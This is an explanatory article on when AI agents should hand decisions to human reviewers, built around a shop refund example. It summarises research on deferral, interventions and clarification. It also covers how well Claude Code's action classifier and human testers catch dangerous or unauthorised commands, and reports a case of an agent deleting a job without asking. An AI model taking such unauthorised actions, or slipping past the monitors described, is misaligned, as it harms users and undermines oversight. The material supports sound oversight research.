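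Even the 84% figure overstates how well the model decides when to escalate. If an error costs 20 or 50 times as much as a review, the model should escalate unless its chance of being right is above 0.95 or 0.98. Almost any plausible estimate of its accuracy then leads to the right choice, which is usually to escalate. When an error cost four times as much as a review, the threshold of 0.75 was close to the model's real accuracy, and it chose correctly in only 48% to 68% of cases.

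The shop could give its agent a similar hint, such as "95% of refusals under the 30-day policy were correct". An agent fine-tuned in this way would calculate an expected cost of $1 for refusing the headphone refund, compare it with $5 for a review, and send the refusal. The hint comes from tickets that predate the new law, so the rule would give the wrong result even if the agent followed it correctly.

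### Reviewers make mistakes too

The cost rule assumes that a person always decides correctly. Learning to defer drops this assumption. It trains a system on past decisions by human experts as well as on the right answers, so that the system can learn which cases the experts handle better. If a reviewer who decides the case afresh is wrong with probability e, escalating costs $5 + e × $20, and the rule becomes:

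p < 1 − review cost ÷ error cost − e

With a reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time, the shop's threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.65. The error rate can also depend on the case and who reviews it, so the choice of reviewer matters as well as the decision to escalate. Staff who don't know about the new law would be wrong on nearly every return it affects, so sending them the headphone case would waste $5. A colleague who follows consumer law might be wrong only 2% of the time, which would put the threshold at 0.73.

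Learning these error rates requires past cases that both the agent and the reviewers decided. If reviewers have only handled cases the agent flagged, the shop has no data on how well they would handle the others.

### High risk doesn't always mean that a review will help

Lin and colleagues note that handing over when calibrated risk passes a threshold is optimal for a single decision, under certain assumptions about costs. In a long run, the damage may be done before a reviewer arrives, so whether a review is worthwhile depends on more than the chance of failure.

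Consider two of the shop's runs, each with an 80% chance of failing. In the first, the agent has drafted a refusal but not sent it, and a reviewer would correct 90% of such mistakes. In the second, the agent has already paid a refund into what is probably a stranger's account, and a reviewer could recover the money 5% of the time. If reviews never spoil a good run, the benefit of a review is:

chance of failure × share of failures the review fixes × error cost − review cost

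For the first run, this is 0.8 × 0.9 × $20 − $5, a gain of $9.40. For the second, it is 0.8 × 0.05 × $20 − $5, a loss of $4.20. A trigger based on risk would treat the two runs identically. The shop may still want to know about the second run, for example to apologise quickly, but that is a separate benefit and should have its own value in the calculation.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured how much this difference matters. They used household tasks in ALFWorld, the text simulation described earlier, with agents built on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. ALFWorld can replay a run exactly, so they could return to the same point and try letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert, or quitting. When the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of situations. Quitting was best in another 48%, because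 by then the expert could no longer complete the task.

They then trained two versions of the same controller on the same information. One learned to predict whether the agent would fail, and the other learned to predict the value of handing over. The average loss compared with the best option was 0.51 for the first and 0.09 for the second, on a scale where success is worth 1 and failure −1. Rescaling a confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve the decisions based on it.

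In a live test on 300 new tasks, the agent could hand over to an expert, which was GPT-5.4, a stronger model. A controller trained on the results of handing over handed over in 35% of runs, and 45% of all runs succeeded. A controller triggered by predicted failure handed over in 48% of runs, and 37% of all runs succeeded. When every run was handed over at the start, 40% succeeded.

The live controller could also quit, and Zhang and colleagues could not determine how much of its advantage came from better handovers and how much from better decisions about when to quit. On average, it scored only 0.03 higher than quitting every task immediately. In earlier tests on two sets of reasoning questions, where the intervention was to have the same model check its answer, the advantage was small. No person took part in any of these experiments, so they show why the benefit of a handover matters but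 don't measure how much a human reviewer adds.

### Interventions that make things worse

A reviewer can also overturn a correct decision. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, describe the balance with two rates. The recovery rate r is the share of failing runs that an intervention turns into successes, and the disruption rate d is the share of good runs that it turns into failures. If a share f of runs would fail without the intervention, then:

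change in success rate = f × r − (1 − f) × d

The intervention therefore helps only when f is greater than d ÷ (r + d).

The trigger was a small trained model that predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out tasks. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the conversation. On multi-step factual questions, an agent built on MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded 64% of the time without these interventions and at most 38.5% of the time with them. With the same trigger, the other two agents' success rates changed little in their best settings.

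On household tasks, where agents usually failed, interventions did slightly better. In a 50-task pilot with the Qwen model, the failure rate was about 89%, the recovery rate 12% and the disruption rate 56%. At those rates, interventions should help when more than 82% of runs would otherwise fail. On the full set, the success rate rose from 5.8% to 8.6% in the best setting.

These interventions came from software and told the agent little about what was wrong, so a person might do much better. But the same arithmetic applies to human review, with f as the trigger's precision, the share of flagged runs that would fail. If reviewers fix 60% of the failing runs they see and spoil 5% of the good ones, review improves results only when f is above about 8%. When failures are rare, a trigger's precision can easily be lower than that. The shop could measure how often reviewers fix and spoil runs in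 a small pilot, as Vasudev and colleagues recommend, before sending them live runs.

### Asking the customer or calling a colleague

A single confidence score doesn't show whether the agent should ask the customer or call a colleague. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents write two numbers at each step. Action confidence was the chance that the next action would help complete the task. Request uncertainty was 0 for a fully specified request, 0.5 if at least one detail was open, and 1 if critical details were missing. The agent had to ask for clarification when request uncertainty was 0.5 or higher.

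The test used online shopping and household tasks. Matsnev removed details from half of them, such as the colour of a product or where to put a mug. In the table, recall is the share of incomplete tasks on which the agent asked a question, and precision is the share of the tasks it asked about that were incomplete.

| Model | Shopping: precision, recall | Household: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|
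| GPT-5.1 | 27%, 11% | 94%, 48% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 55%, 70% | 59%, 93% |
| GLM-4.7 | 69%, 83% | 74%, 61% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 50%, 51% | 56%, 74% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25%, 26% | 71%, 73% |

Matsnev reports that the new method's F1 score on household tasks was on average 73% higher than that of a single confidence score, a large improvement from a low base. Half the tasks were incomplete, so an agent that always asked would have an F1 of 0.67. The new method averaged 0.68 on household tasks and 0.46 on shopping tasks. On shopping tasks, GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS did worse than random guessing, possibly because even a complete shopping request leaves some choices open.

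The best threshold also depended on the model. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 on household tasks improved DeepSeek's F1 from 0.72 to 0.88, but GPT-5.1 still asked about only 4% of incomplete requests. Writing the extra number may have distracted the agents from the task. Average success across all models and benchmarks was 28.6% with a simple confidence score and 27.0% with the new method.

At the shop, request uncertainty could flag "cancel my order" from a customer with two orders. The headphone request is complete, so its request uncertainty should be near 0. It would then go to a colleague only if the agent had low action confidence, which is unlikely once the agent has read the 30-day policy.

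### A larger model before a person

If human review is expensive, the agent can consult a larger model first. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025) tested this approach on multiple-choice questions in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*. A small model answers first, and a larger model answers instead if the small model's confidence is too low. If the uncertainty about either model's confidence is too high, the question goes to a human expert.

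The best way to judge the small model's answer was usually to have the larger model read it and estimate the probability that it was right. Reading an answer takes less computing than writing a new one. With Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, this method raised the accuracy gained per unit of extra computing cost by 118% on easy school science questions and 38% on harder ones, compared with always using the larger model. On two sets of medical questions, the differences were 6% and −4%, both within the margin of error. Having the small model judge its own answers produced no clear gain on any set.

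The cascade adjusted its thresholds as it worked, and its combined penalty for errors, computing and human help was lower than that of either model alone on three of the four sets. But the experiment used the answer key in place of human experts, so the simulated expert was always right, and consulting it carried a tenth of the penalty for an error. The system also received the right answer only for questions it passed to the expert, so in live use it would get no feedback on its confident mistakes, the ones it most needs to learn from.

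A larger model might correct the support agent's arithmetic or its reading of a long complaint, but it probably wouldn't correct a refusal based on an outdated policy page if both models rely on that page.

### Should the agent ask, or should something else stop it?

An agent that decides for itself when to hand over can ask for help as soon as it meets a problem, if it has a way to, such as the tool for calling a person in ImpasseBench. But its threshold for asking is hidden and differs between models, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found. A misunderstanding that causes a mistake can also stop the agent from asking for help.

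Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case where a user told the coding agent to "cancel my job". The agent found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it without asking. The shop's agent could do the same when a customer writes "cancel my order".

Anthropic uses a separate classifier, a language model that checks an agent's actions before they take effect. Harmless actions, such as reading files, skip the check. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. A quick first stage flags suspicious actions, and a second stage reasons about the flagged ones.

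On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. They missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. The quick stage alone missed fewer (6.6%) but wrongly blocked 8.5% of normal calls. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous requests, found a much higher miss rate.

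When an action is blocked, the agent gets the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. The system calls the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so most false alarms just make the agent try again.

The classifier checks only for harmful or unauthorised actions. Sending a polite refusal is part of the support agent's normal job, so a similar classifier would probably let the headphone refusal through. But an outside trigger can enforce a rule that doesn't depend on anyone's confidence, such as "a person must approve every refusal of more than $200".

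### How often deployed agents ask

Published figures on deployed agents come mostly from Anthropic. In February 2026, the company published a study of how people use Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it, according to a summary from CFA UK, a professional body for investment managers. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?* reports that Claude Code stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to gather diagnostic information in 21%, and to clarify a vague request in 13%.

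These numbers show that a deployed agent does stop, but not whether it stops at the right moments. A count of questions omits the times when the agent should have asked but didn't. To measure those, someone would have to label the runs in which the agent asked nothing, as HiL-Bench and AgentAbstain do for test tasks.

Experienced users let Claude Code run without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted more often when something looked unusual. They may have learned when to pay attention, but they could interrupt only when they noticed a problem.

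### How well people review

Before auto mode, Claude Code asked users to approve many individual actions, and they approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. They rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they examined plans more closely than single commands, although some rejections may have reflected taste. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips approval.

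To test human reviewers, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the request on the screen changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while the auto-mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

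The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than people working on real projects. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that its classifier beats manual approval. Still, the gap is too large for these problems to explain easily. The software developer Simon Willison points out that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. The testers rejected only 6 of those 116 commands.

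With a catch rate this low, a review can cost more than it saves. If an error costs $20 and a review costs $5, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors saves an average of only $2.72 per review, even when the agent is certain to be wrong. An error would have to cost at least 7.4 times as much as a review for this reviewer to be worth calling.

The shop's reviewers would see only flagged runs, which could make them more attentive than testers approving a long stream of routine commands. But if most flags are false alarms, reviewers may get used to approving them too. Each unnecessary review could then make them less likely to catch the next mistake, an effect that the simple rule leaves out. Raising the threshold to send more runs for review might therefore catch fewer failures.

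Reviewers can also miss a mistake because they see too little of the case. Even an attentive reviewer would probably approve the headphone refusal if the screen showed only the draft message and the 30-day policy. To measure how often reviewers miss mistakes, the shop could add a few known ones to the flagged runs each week, including some that the policy page appears to justify, and count how many are caught.
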